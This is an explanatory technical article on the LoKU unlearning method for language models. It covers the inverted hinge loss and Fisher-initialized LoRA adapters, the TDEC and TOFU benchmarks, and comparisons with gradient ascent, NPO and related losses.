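# Inverted Hinge Loss and Fisher-Initialized LoRA (FILA) for Unlearning in Language Models

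## The task of unlearning and how it is measured

Low-rank Knowledge Unlearning (LoKU) is a method for making a trained language model forget chosen pieces of its training text by training only small matrices added to the model. It combines a loss function, the inverted hinge loss (IHL), with Fisher-Initialization of Low-rank Adapters (FILA), a way of setting the initial values of these matrices. Sungmin Cha of New York University, Sungjun Cho of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Dasol Hwang and Moontae Lee of LG AI Research introduced the method in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*. They posted the paper on arXiv in August 2024, presented a version at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop as *Towards Robust and Cost-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for Large Language Models*, and published the final version at the ICLR conference in 2025.

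### Why remove text, and what removal means

Language models memorize some of their training text word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who has never seen the training data can extract gigabytes of it from open models such as GPT-Neo and closed ones such as ChatGPT. Some of this text is private. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot Iruda, which gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers and in 2021 became the first AI system to be sued under the Personal Information Protection Act. Other memorized text is under copyright, and Cha and colleagues cite the lawsuits against OpenAI over its use of articles in pretraining.

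The law is a second reason for unlearning. Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that whoever controls their personal data erase it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, archiving and legal claims.

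A text can't be deleted directly from a trained model, because training spreads its influence over millions or billions of weights. The sure way to remove it is to retrain from scratch without it. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, make this the standard of *exact* unlearning. The full training data $D$ is divided into the **forget set** $D_f$, which the model should forget, and the rest, $D_r$. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many different models. Unlearning is therefore exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained on $D_r$ alone.

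Few developers could afford to retrain a large model at every request. Jang and colleagues estimated that their unlearning method needed about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining, for a model with 2.7 billion weights. Hence the interest in *approximate* unlearning, for which Liu and colleagues also give a formal definition: for any set $E$ of possible models,

$$P(\text{unlearned model} \in E) \le \frac{1}{\delta}\, P(\text{retrained model} \in E).$$

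With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, unlearning must not produce any kind of model more than twice as often as retraining would. Cha and colleagues use "approximate" more loosely, to mean any removal of specific knowledge without retraining from scratch. They evaluate unlearning by testing the finished model, which does not provide this kind of formal guarantee.

Forgetting counts for little unless the model still works, since a model that has lost everything has also lost the forget set. The goal is to make the model ignorant of the removed data, not as wrong as possible about it. Liu and colleagues point out that unusually bad predictions on that data reveal that the model once learned it. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) also cites work suggesting that unlearning one person's data can weaken the privacy of others, which no test on the forget set can detect.

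In practice, the **retain set** is often a smaller text chosen to represent the knowledge the model should keep, because training on the whole remaining corpus to forget a few pages is impractical.

### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score, the **logit** $y^{(v)}$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

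$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(y^{(x_t)})}{\sum_v \exp(y^{(v)})}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Ordinary training minimizes the next-token prediction loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the true tokens:

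$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

If the first of the three tokens is the true one, its loss is $-\ln 0.67$, or about 0.41. **Gradient ascent (GA)**, which Jang and colleagues proposed for forgetting specific sequences, uses the same loss but updates the model to raise it on the forget set. If the updates lower the true token's logit from 2 to 0 and leave the others unchanged, its probability falls to 0.21 and its loss rises to 1.55. The loss has no upper bound, which is why GA tends to become unstable.

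Nothing in GA protects the rest of the model's knowledge. **Gradient difference (GD)** adds ordinary training on the retain set, and minimizes

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(D_f) + L(D_r).$$

The formula comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which credits the method to Liu and colleagues. *TOFU* pairs each example from the forget set with one random example from the retain set, so the computation grows with the size of the forget set rather than the whole training set. GD is the main baseline in the LoKU experiments. LoKU keeps the formula's second term and replaces the first.

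### LoRA, and what a low rank costs

Both methods, in their usual form, update every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way to train, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed it for adapting large models to new tasks. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$, of size $d \times k$, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \text{ of size } d \times r, \quad A \text{ of size } r \times k.$$

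The **rank** $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. At the start, $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model behaves as before. FILA instead fills both matrices with a part of $W$ that seems specific to the forget set. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ so that the model runs as fast as it did originally.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three.

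A low rank limits how the adapter can change the matrix. With $r = 1$, every row of $BA$ is a multiple of the single row in $A$, so the adapter can shift the matrix in only one pattern. A higher rank allows more patterns. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs only a few. But in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found that when they trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, the changes had a rank 10 to 100 times that of usual LoRA settings. After four passes over a set of programming exercises, adapters of rank 16 solved 36% of the problems in a coding benchmark, rank 64 solved 42%, and rank 256 solved 50%. Full training also peaked at 50%.

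That paper's result on forgetting is more encouraging for unlearning. Models trained with LoRA lost less of their general ability than fully fine-tuned ones. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports the same even where both kinds of model had fitted the new task equally well, but it also found that LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones at large learning rates.

In these two studies, "forgetting" means accidental loss, which unlearning tries to avoid. Deliberate forgetting is another task the model must be trained to do. A low rank should therefore help protect the retained knowledge, but it may also leave the adapter too little freedom to remove the forget set. Cha and colleagues hoped that this restriction would stabilize unlearning, but found that standard LoRA adapters trained with GD did not forget enough in the time allowed. They developed FILA to address this problem.

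### The Training Data Extraction Challenge

The first of their two test beds uses text that a model really did memorize in pretraining. The Training Data Extraction Challenge (TDEC) began as a contest for attackers. *SaTML Training Data Extraction Challenge*, which describes one entry, gives the rules: contestants received 50 tokens of training text and had to get the next 50 out of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights. Unlearning researchers reuse the material for the opposite purpose. It consists of passages from the Pile, GPT-Neo's 825-gigabyte training corpus, that are known to be fairly easy to extract. (Jang and colleagues put the pool at 15,000 passages, Cha and colleagues at 20,000.)

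Cha and colleagues repeat each experiment with five forget sets, each made of 32 randomly drawn passages of 200 tokens. The retain set is a portion of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The number 32 follows earlier work in which Jang and colleagues saw little damage to the model when they removed up to 32 passages at once, but substantial damage when they removed 128. The damage almost vanished when they removed the 128 in four batches.

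Two measures, both from the work of Jang and colleagues, decide whether a passage counts as forgotten. **Memorization accuracy (MA)**, which they took over from an earlier study, is the share of positions at which the model's likeliest next token is the true one:

$$\mathrm{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_v\, p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\}.$$

**Extraction likelihood (EL)** is closer to an actual attack. The experimenter cuts the passage after some token, gives the model the first part and lets it continue. The score for that cut is the share of the continuation's runs of $n$ tokens that also occur in the true remainder. EL is the average over all the cuts,

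$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \mathrm{OVERLAP}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\, x_{\ge t}\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the continuation. Both groups of researchers set $n$ to 10, so a few familiar words in a row do not count as a leak.

Neither measure needs to reach zero. Much of any text is guessable, and a model will get many tokens right in a passage it has never seen. Jang and colleagues therefore ran the models on 10,000 unseen passages and took the averages as thresholds. For the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights these are an EL of 5.68% and an MA of 33.27%. A forget set counts as forgotten once its own averages are no higher than both thresholds. To see what the model has kept, the experimenters then use nine multiple-choice and similar tests of reasoning, four dialogue datasets, and perplexity on held-out text from the Pile. (Perplexity is the exponential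 of the average loss per token; lower is better.)

MA depends only on the top-ranked token, a weakness that matters particularly for LoKU. If the true token has a probability of 0.49 and another token has 0.50, MA counts the prediction as a complete miss, although anyone who could see the probabilities, or who sampled from the model a few times, would soon recover the original. EL has the same weakness when the model always continues with its most likely token, as it did in Jang and colleagues' tests. IHL works by promoting the most likely wrong token over the true one, which is almost exactly the change that improves scores on these measures.

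### TOFU

TDEC also lacks a proper baseline, because there is no GPT-Neo that has never seen the 32 passages. Maini and colleagues got around this problem by inventing the knowledge to be forgotten. Their benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), has since become widely used, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it "the de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

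TOFU contains 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. The experimenter first fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20). Because fine-tuning takes little compute, the experimenter can also train a **reference model** on only the remaining authors. This is exact unlearning on a small scale, and it shows how a model behaves when it has never been trained on the missing authors. TOFU's main limitation, as the TOFU paper acknowledges, is that it only tests the removal of knowledge learned in fine-tuning, while private text usually enters a model during pretraining.

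The comparison rests on the **truth ratio**. One of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. For the question about her genre, TOFU supplies a reworded correct answer $\tilde a$ and five wrong answers in the same style, such as one that names romance. The truth ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over the wrong answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

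where $q$ is the question and the exponents correct for the length of each answer. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, and the model evidently still knows the author. A ratio near 1 means that it has no preference. The rewording matters because a model may stop reciting the exact sentence it was trained on and still favor the fact. Unlike MA, the ratio would expose such a model.

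Each question in the forget set yields one ratio for the unlearned model and one for the reference model. **Forget quality** is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on these two sets of ratios. The test measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A p-value below 0.05, the conventional threshold, is taken to mean that the models differ and that traces of the forget set remain. Above 0.05, the test detects no difference, which usually counts as success. Maini and colleagues found that a model trained on all the authors scored about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ against a reference model, while pairs of reference models trained on different shares of the data scored between 0.77 and 0.99 on the forget data.

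A pass is limited evidence that the two distributions match closely, especially on the smallest task. The 1% task covers 2 authors and has only 40 questions, so by the formula in the TOFU paper the distributions can differ by as much as 0.30 at some point before the p-value drops below 0.05. On the 10% task, with 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 0.10, so the same p-value indicates a much closer match.

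A model that produces gibberish can also pass the forget quality test, because it gives right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities, and its truth ratios may then resemble those of the reference model. TOFU therefore pairs forget quality with **model utility**, which covers three sets of questions: the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set, the benchmark records the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct wording (ROUGE-L), and a rescaled truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

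## Choosing the forgetting loss: gradient ascent or inverted hinge loss

LoKU replaces gradient ascent on the forget set with the inverted hinge loss. The two losses differ in their gradients with respect to the logits. If a token's gradient is positive, a training step pushes its logit down; if it is negative, the step pushes the logit up. The size of the gradient is the strength of the push. (Training changes the weights rather than the logits themselves, so these gradients show where a loss steers the predictions, not exactly where they end up.)

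### What gradient ascent does to each token

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the true next token and $p(v)$ that of any other token $v$. GA raises the loss $-\log p(x)$, which amounts to minimizing $\log p(x)$. By the softmax formula,

$$\log p(x) = y^{(x)} - \log \sum_u \exp(y^{(u)}).$$

The derivative of the logarithm of the sum with respect to any token's logit is that token's probability, so

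$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial y^{(v)}} = \begin{cases} 1 - p(x) & \text{if } v \text{ is the true token} \\ -p(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each step pushes the true token down in proportion to $1 - p(x)$ and every other token up in proportion to its current probability.

Cha and colleagues make three criticisms of gradient ascent (GA). One is *gradient spread*: GA raises the scores of all the other tokens in a large vocabulary, although only a few of them would make sense in the passage. The effect on implausible tokens is small in any single prediction, because GA raises each of these scores in proportion to the token's probability. The survey *SoK* (2025) points out the related weakness that GA does not specify what the model should write in place of the forgotten text.

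Another complaint is that the loss is unbounded. Cutting the true token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers $\log p(x)$ from −4.6 to −9.2. This is as large a drop as cutting the probability from 1 to 0.01, even though the token was already very unlikely.

The last complaint about GA is that it damages the model's ability to write fluent text. Some passages need fewer updates than others, but GA keeps updating them all. Its gradient is strongest on tokens the model has already unlearned. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while a memorized token with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.01. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame this undiminished push for what they call catastrophic collapse. When they ran GA on TOFU, model utility soon fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, and the model began to write gibberish.

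### The inverted hinge loss

The ordinary hinge loss, known from support vector machines, penalizes a classifier until the correct class beats the others by a set margin. Cha and colleagues turn it around so that training makes the true token lose. For one position in the text,

$$L_{\text{IHL}} = 1 + p(x) - p(v^*),$$

where $v^*$ is the **replacement token**, the likeliest token other than the true one. The difference $p(x) - p(v^*)$ is the quantity that *SAUL* (2026), a later unlearning paper, calls the prediction margin. It is positive exactly when the true token ranks first. IHL is therefore above 1 while the model still prefers the true token, and below 1 once the replacement token has overtaken it.

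The gradient follows from two facts about the softmax function. Raising a token's own logit changes its probability at the rate $p(a)(1 - p(a))$, and raising another token's logit changes it at the rate $-p(a)\,p(b)$. Applying both to $p(x)$ and $p(v^*)$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{IHL}}}{\partial y^{(v)}} = \begin{cases} p(x)\,\big(1 - p(x) + p(v^*)\big) & \text{if } v \text{ is the true token} \\ -p(v^*)\,\big(1 - p(v^*) + p(x)\big) & \text{if } v = v^* \\ p(v)\,\big(p(v^*) - p(x)\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

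Suppose a memorized text contains an address on Elm Street, and only four tokens can follow "Elm". The table gives the gradients before unlearning and later, when "Road" has become the most likely token.

| Token | Probability before | GA | IHL | Probability after | GA | IHL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street (true) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.018 |
| Road (replacement) | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.168 |
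| Avenue | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.035 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.095 |
| Lane | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.015 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.055 |

At first the two losses push "Street" down about equally hard, but "Road" receives two thirds of the upward push under GA and 86% under IHL. IHL reduces gradient spread through this concentration, which depends on how close the probabilities of the true and replacement tokens are. For the remaining tokens, IHL multiplies the GA gradient by $p(x) - p(v^*)$, which shrinks to zero as the two probabilities become equal. When the true token has nearly all the probability, the factor is close to 1 and IHL spreads its push over the unlikely tokens much as GA does.

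The two losses differ more after forgetting. GA now pushes "Street" down more than three times as hard as it did at the start, while IHL's push has dropped to about a twentieth of its starting value. Under IHL, passages the model has already forgotten therefore stop dominating the updates.

The paper's main text misprints the third case as $p(v)(p(v^*) - p(x) - 1)$, but Appendix A has the correct version. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the gradients over the vocabulary must sum to zero, as they do in each column of the table. With the extra −1, "Avenue" and "Lane" would start with gradients of −0.105 and −0.045, and the sum would be −0.10. After forgetting, IHL lowers the logits of these two tokens, but the misprinted formula would have it raise them.

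### What the bound does and does not guarantee

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so IHL always lies between 0 and 2. Its gradients are also bounded. Since $p(v^*)$ cannot exceed $1 - p(x)$, the gradient for the true token is at most $2p(x)(1 - p(x))$, which never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as $p(x)$ does.

An example with a vocabulary of two tokens shows the effect over a long run. The tokens start with equal probabilities, and training adjusts their logits directly. Under GA, the gap between the logits soon grows at a nearly constant rate of 2 per unit of training (step size times number of steps). Under IHL, it grows at the rate $4p(x)(1 - p(x))$, which shrinks as the true token's probability $p(x)$ falls. After 1,000 units, the gap is about 2,000 under GA and about 8 under IHL. In a real model, every logit depends on weights that the model also uses for other text, so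 a gap that keeps growing at GA's rate is likely to harm performance on that text.

But a bounded loss doesn't always have a stopping point. The ordinary hinge loss has one because a cut-off sets the loss and its gradient to zero once the margin is large enough. IHL has no such cut-off, and adding one at zero would change nothing, because the loss never goes below zero. It reaches zero only if the replacement token has a probability of 1.

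IHL keeps raising the probability of the replacement token even after it has overtaken the true token. Cha and colleagues observe that the scores of the remaining tokens fall at this stage, and they present this as part of what keeps training stable. The same effect also concentrates the prediction on a single wrong token. Suppose "Street" has a probability of practically zero, and "Road", "Avenue" and "Lane" have 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A model that had never seen the address might well be this unsure. The IHL gradients for their scores are −0.24, 0.14 and 0.10, so further training pushes the model away from this uncertainty and toward complete confidence in "Elm Road", where IHL reaches its minimum.

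How far training goes in this direction depends on the retain set, the optimizer, and when the developer stops. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW, which Cha and colleagues also use on TOFU, compensates for the overall scale of the gradient. As the IHL gradient fades, the loss on the retain set therefore gains influence over the direction of the steps, rather than the steps simply becoming smaller.

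The choice of replacement token carries a separate risk. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) analyzes GA under the assumption that the second most likely token is typically a synonym of the sensitive one or a highly plausible alternative. If the second most likely token after "Street" were "St.", IHL would promote it and the model would still produce the address, even though the token would count as forgotten under memorization accuracy. The paper criticizes GA, but the point applies at least as much to IHL, which gives the second most likely token most of the upward push.

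### Losses that stop or fade in other ways

Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, developed a similar loss at the same time and kept the cut-off. They worked with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text label, and minimized

$$\max\big[0,\; m + s(\text{true label}) - \max s(\text{other label})\big],$$

where $s$ is the similarity score and $m \ge 0$ is a margin that the developer chooses. With $m = 0$, the loss drops to zero as soon as any other label scores higher, and an image that the model already gets wrong causes no update at all. If probabilities take the place of the similarity scores and $m$ is 1, the formula turns into IHL. A margin of 1 is the smallest at which the cut-off can never act.

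Tan and Gong tested the clipped loss by making CLIP forget certain dog breeds, with extra terms that kept its other predictions close to the original. Accuracy on the forgotten breeds fell from 93% to 2%, while accuracy on the other breeds fell from 66% to 55%. GA without such terms removed the chosen breeds completely but left only 2% accuracy on the rest. Much of the clipped loss's forgetting did not carry over to photographs from a different dataset, where the model lost only 27% of its original accuracy on the forgotten breeds, against 85% for GA with a similar protective term. The clipped loss again preserved more of the model's other knowledge than GA did.

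Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, apply a clipped hinge to language models and measure the margin in logits:

$$y^{(x)} - \log \sum_{v \in S} \exp(y^{(v)}),$$

where $S$ contains the $k$ likeliest tokens other than the true one. (The full formula has a further parameter that sets how much the strongest rival counts.) In the Elm Street example with all three rivals in $S$, this margin falls from 0.85 to −4.60. Once it is far enough below a chosen threshold, the token's gradient is zero, so nothing drives the replacement toward certainty.

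They chose logits because a penalty on probabilities can have a weak gradient when the true token dominates. The same criticism applies to IHL. When the true token's probability is 0.99, IHL's gradient on that token's logit is at most 0.02, which may help explain why it made slow progress with ordinary LoRA adapters. GA's gradient is also small at that point, at 0.01, but it grows as the probability falls.

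Di Gennaro and colleagues also prove that modest changes at many positions can protect a long passage. If the true token has a probability of at most one half at 40 positions, the chance of sampling the whole passage word for word is at most $0.5^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. The same reasoning applies to IHL, because the true token's probability must be below one half once another token is more probable. This bound does not protect against paraphrase, a limitation Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

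Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the direction of GA and reduces its strength. The idea comes from training on human preferences between pairs of answers, except that NPO uses only the rejected answers, here the passages to be forgotten. If $p_\theta(s)$ is the current probability of a whole passage and $p_0(s)$ its probability before unlearning, the loss is

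$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_0(s)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

and its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(s)^\beta}{p_\theta(s)^\beta + p_0(s)^\beta}.$$

The weight $W$ starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to 0.18 when the passage has become ten times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches GA. For a simple logistic regression model with nearly unrelated forget examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The two-token calculation above shows the same kind of slowdown for IHL, though it is far from a proof for a language model.

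How much protection $W$ gives depends on when it falls. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that it drops rapidly from 1 to 0 during training. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) found most weights still close to 1 in the first pass over the data, so NPO begins much like GA and may do harm before it slows down. Unlike NPO, IHL needs no record of the original model's probabilities and weakens separately for each token. All the tokens of a passage share one weight in NPO, and Yin, Liu and colleagues point out in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) that a single deeply suppressed token can therefore switch off the training signal for the whole passage. NPO also leaves unchanged how GA divides the upward push among the other tokens.

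### Does lasting forgetting need lasting pressure?

Yin and colleagues raise an objection to any loss whose gradient shrinks as the model forgets. For all 14 unlearning methods they tested, fine-tuning the unlearned model on a few examples from the forget set brought back much of the other forgotten material. At the most uncertain position of each answer, nearly all of the unlearned models still favored the true token more than a model never trained on the forget set did.

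Their explanation starts with what they call token-saturating losses, whose gradient on the true token's logit vanishes as that token's probability approaches zero. Because the forget and retain sets share much of their wording, training on the retain set tends to keep the forgotten tokens' probabilities from falling, and a loss whose gradient has vanished cannot lower them further.

The experiments do not include IHL, but it fits the definition because its gradient for the true token is never more than $2p(x)$. In the second half of the Elm Street example, IHL still widens the gap between the logits of "Street" and "Road", mostly by raising "Road", but at about a tenth of the rate under GA. This effect also fades as the probability of "Road" approaches 1. This suggests that text forgotten with IHL would return after brief fine-tuning, though this is an inference from the formula.

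But saturation cannot be the whole explanation. Gradient difference keeps pushing the forgotten tokens down at nearly full strength, yet they ended up in the same range as under the saturating losses, except in one large model that had lost its general abilities. Plain GA pushed the tokens far lower and wrecked the model. For losses like gradient difference, Yin and colleagues have to assume, rather than derive, that the retain set keeps the forgotten tokens from falling further.

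Their remedy adds a hinge on the gap in log-probability between the true token and its most likely alternative. The loss pushes the gap down strongly until it reaches the level of a model trained without the forget set, and weakens only well below that level. This made the forgotten material harder to recover for every method they tested, but most of the models lost much of their utility, which Cha and colleagues designed IHL to preserve.

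## Preparing the adapters with Fisher information

IHL tends to unlearn slowly with ordinary LoRA adapters. To forget 32 TDEC passages, the GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights needed an average of 6.6 passes over the data when all its weights could change, and 17.8 with rank-16 adapters. (The smallest GPT-Neo needed fewer passes with adapters.) Cha and colleagues worry that the extra passes overfit the model to the forget set and make it lose other knowledge. They hypothesize that LoRA's random starting values and low rank together restrict the updates too tightly for the precise changes IHL requires. *SC-LoRA* (Luo, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) lists slow convergence as a general weakness of LoRA, not just a problem in unlearning.

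The starting values matter because each adapter matrix's gradient depends on the other matrix. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss for the full matrix $W$, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^T$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^TG$. Standard LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, so $A$ doesn't change in the first step, and $B$ can only combine $A$'s random rows. Sixteen random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space capture, on average, 0.4% of the squared length of a row of $G$.

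FILA's idea of initializing the adapter with part of $W$ comes from PiSSA, a 2024 method for ordinary fine-tuning. PiSSA uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with a size called its singular value. The $r$ largest pieces add up to the closest rank-$r$ approximation of the matrix, and PiSSA puts them in the adapter regardless of the task. FILA first rescales the matrix so that the pieces most important for the forget set tend to be the largest.

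### Scoring the weights

FILA begins by measuring how strongly the model's predictions on a dataset depend on each weight. The **empirical Fisher information** is the average squared gradient of the ordinary next-token loss:

$$\hat F_W(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W}\right)^2.$$

The squaring applies to each entry separately, so the result has the same shape as $W$. (The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which would be far too many to compute. FILA needs only the diagonal.)

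A weight can score highly on the forget set simply because the model needs it to write grammatical English. FILA therefore divides the score on the forget set by the score on the retain set, again entry by entry, to get the relative Fisher information:

$$\hat F_W^{\text{rel}} = \frac{\hat F_W(D_f)}{\hat F_W(D_r)}.$$

Suppose a weight has gradients of 3 and −1 on two forget passages, and 1 and −1 on two retain passages. Its Fisher information is 5 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, a ratio of 5. Another weight has gradients of 10 and 10 on the forget passages, and 10 and −10 on the retain passages. Its Fisher information is 100 on both sets, so its ratio is only 1.

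The ratio becomes unreliable when a weight hardly affects the retain set. A weight with Fisher information of $10^{-5}$ on the forget set and $10^{-10}$ on the retain set gets a ratio of 100,000, although it barely matters to either set. A common safeguard is to add a small constant to the denominator, but the paper's formula doesn't include one. FILA then sums the ratios in each row, so one such ratio could exceed the total of thousands of ordinary ones.

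### Splitting the matrix

The adapter should copy $W$ most accurately where the ratios are high. Cha and colleagues write this as a weighted low-rank approximation problem:

$$\min_{A,B}\sum_{i,j}\left([\hat F_W^{\text{rel}}]_{ij}\,(W-BA)_{ij}\right)^2.$$

If all the ratios were equal, the SVD would give the answer directly. When they differ between entries, no general formula exists, so the developer would have to find a solution iteratively for every adapted matrix, which would use up much of the computation that LoRA saves.

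Cha and colleagues therefore treat all the weights in a row as equally important. They add up the ratios in each row and take the square root. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of these row values, the problem becomes

$$\min_{A,B}\left\| D(W-BA)\right\|.$$

This version has an exact solution because $D(W-BA) = DW - (DB)A$. Rescaling the rows of $BA$ only rescales the rows of $B$, and the rank stays the same. FILA can therefore run an ordinary SVD on $DW$, keep the $r$ largest pieces $USV^T$, and undo the scaling:

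$$B^* = D^{-1}US^{1/2}, \qquad A^* = S^{1/2}V^T.$$

Finally, FILA subtracts the product of the initial adapter matrices, $B^*A^*$, from the original weight matrix $W$ and freezes the result, $W^* = W - B^*A^*$. Since $W^* + B^*A^* = W$, the model gives the same outputs as before until training begins.

Each row of $W$ produces one output of the layer, so the shortcut ranks whole outputs and loses the detail of which inputs matter to each. The shortcut also weakens the weighting, since a row sum of 9 multiplies the squared error by 9, while a ratio of 9 in the entry-by-entry problem multiplies it by 81.

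### A rank-1 example

Take a matrix whose rows have ratio sums of 9 and 1. The row values in $D$ are then 3 and 1:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad DW = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest piece of $DW$ is its first row, with a singular value of 3. The formulas give $B^* = (0.58,\ 0)^T$ and $A^* = (1.73,\ 0)$, so the matrix splits into

$$B^*A^* = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^* = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

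PiSSA would have put the second row in the adapter, because 2 is larger than 1. FILA would have done the same if the row sums had been 3 and 1, since the first row of $DW$ would then have a size of only 1.73. FILA's choice depends on both a row's importance and the size of its weights, so a large row can end up in the adapter even if it matters little to the forget set.

Removing a standard LoRA adapter restores the original model, but removing a FILA adapter leaves $W^*$, which in this example has lost its entire first row. A developer who may want to undo the unlearning must keep a copy of $W$ or of the starting adapter. The developer can distribute the change as an add-on to the original weights by combining the trained adapter with the negative of the starting one, which gives an adapter of rank up to $2r$.

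Freezing $W^*$ does not fully protect the second output either. In the first training step, changes to $B$ can alter both entries in the first column of the product, and changes to $A$ can alter both entries in the first row. The bottom-right entry barely changes in that step, but it can change more once both matrices have changed. FILA influences where training starts, but the adapter can still become any matrix of its rank.

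The starting values also affect the speed of training. If the row sums were 900 and 100, FILA would split the matrix the same way, but $B^*$ would contain 0.18 and $A^*$ would contain 5.48. Because AdamW compensates for the scale of the gradient, an early step could move the product about two and a half times as far. So some of FILA's speed may come from the scale of its starting values rather than its choice of weights.

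### VILA and the mean gradient

*Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) keeps FILA's way of splitting the matrix but scores the weights differently. Its method is VILA (Variance-based Importance estimation and efficient Low-rank Adaptation).

Their first objection is statistical. Cha and colleagues describe Fisher information as the variance of the gradient, but the average squared gradient equals the variance only if the average gradient is zero. This is roughly true over all the training data once training has converged, since otherwise a further step could still lower the loss. It need not hold for a forget set that someone has picked for its content. VILA therefore subtracts the squared mean. For the gradient $g$ of a single weight,

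$$\mathrm{Var}_D[g] = \mathbb{E}_D[g^2] - \left(\mathbb{E}_D[g]\right)^2.$$

In the earlier example, the weight with forget gradients of 3 and −1 now has a variance of 4 on the forget set, and its ratio drops from 5 to 4. The weight with forget gradients of 10 and 10 has a variance of zero, so its ratio drops from 1 to 0. This is strange for unlearning, because moving this weight in one direction would raise the loss on both forget passages, and a large, consistent gradient seems a good reason to select a weight.

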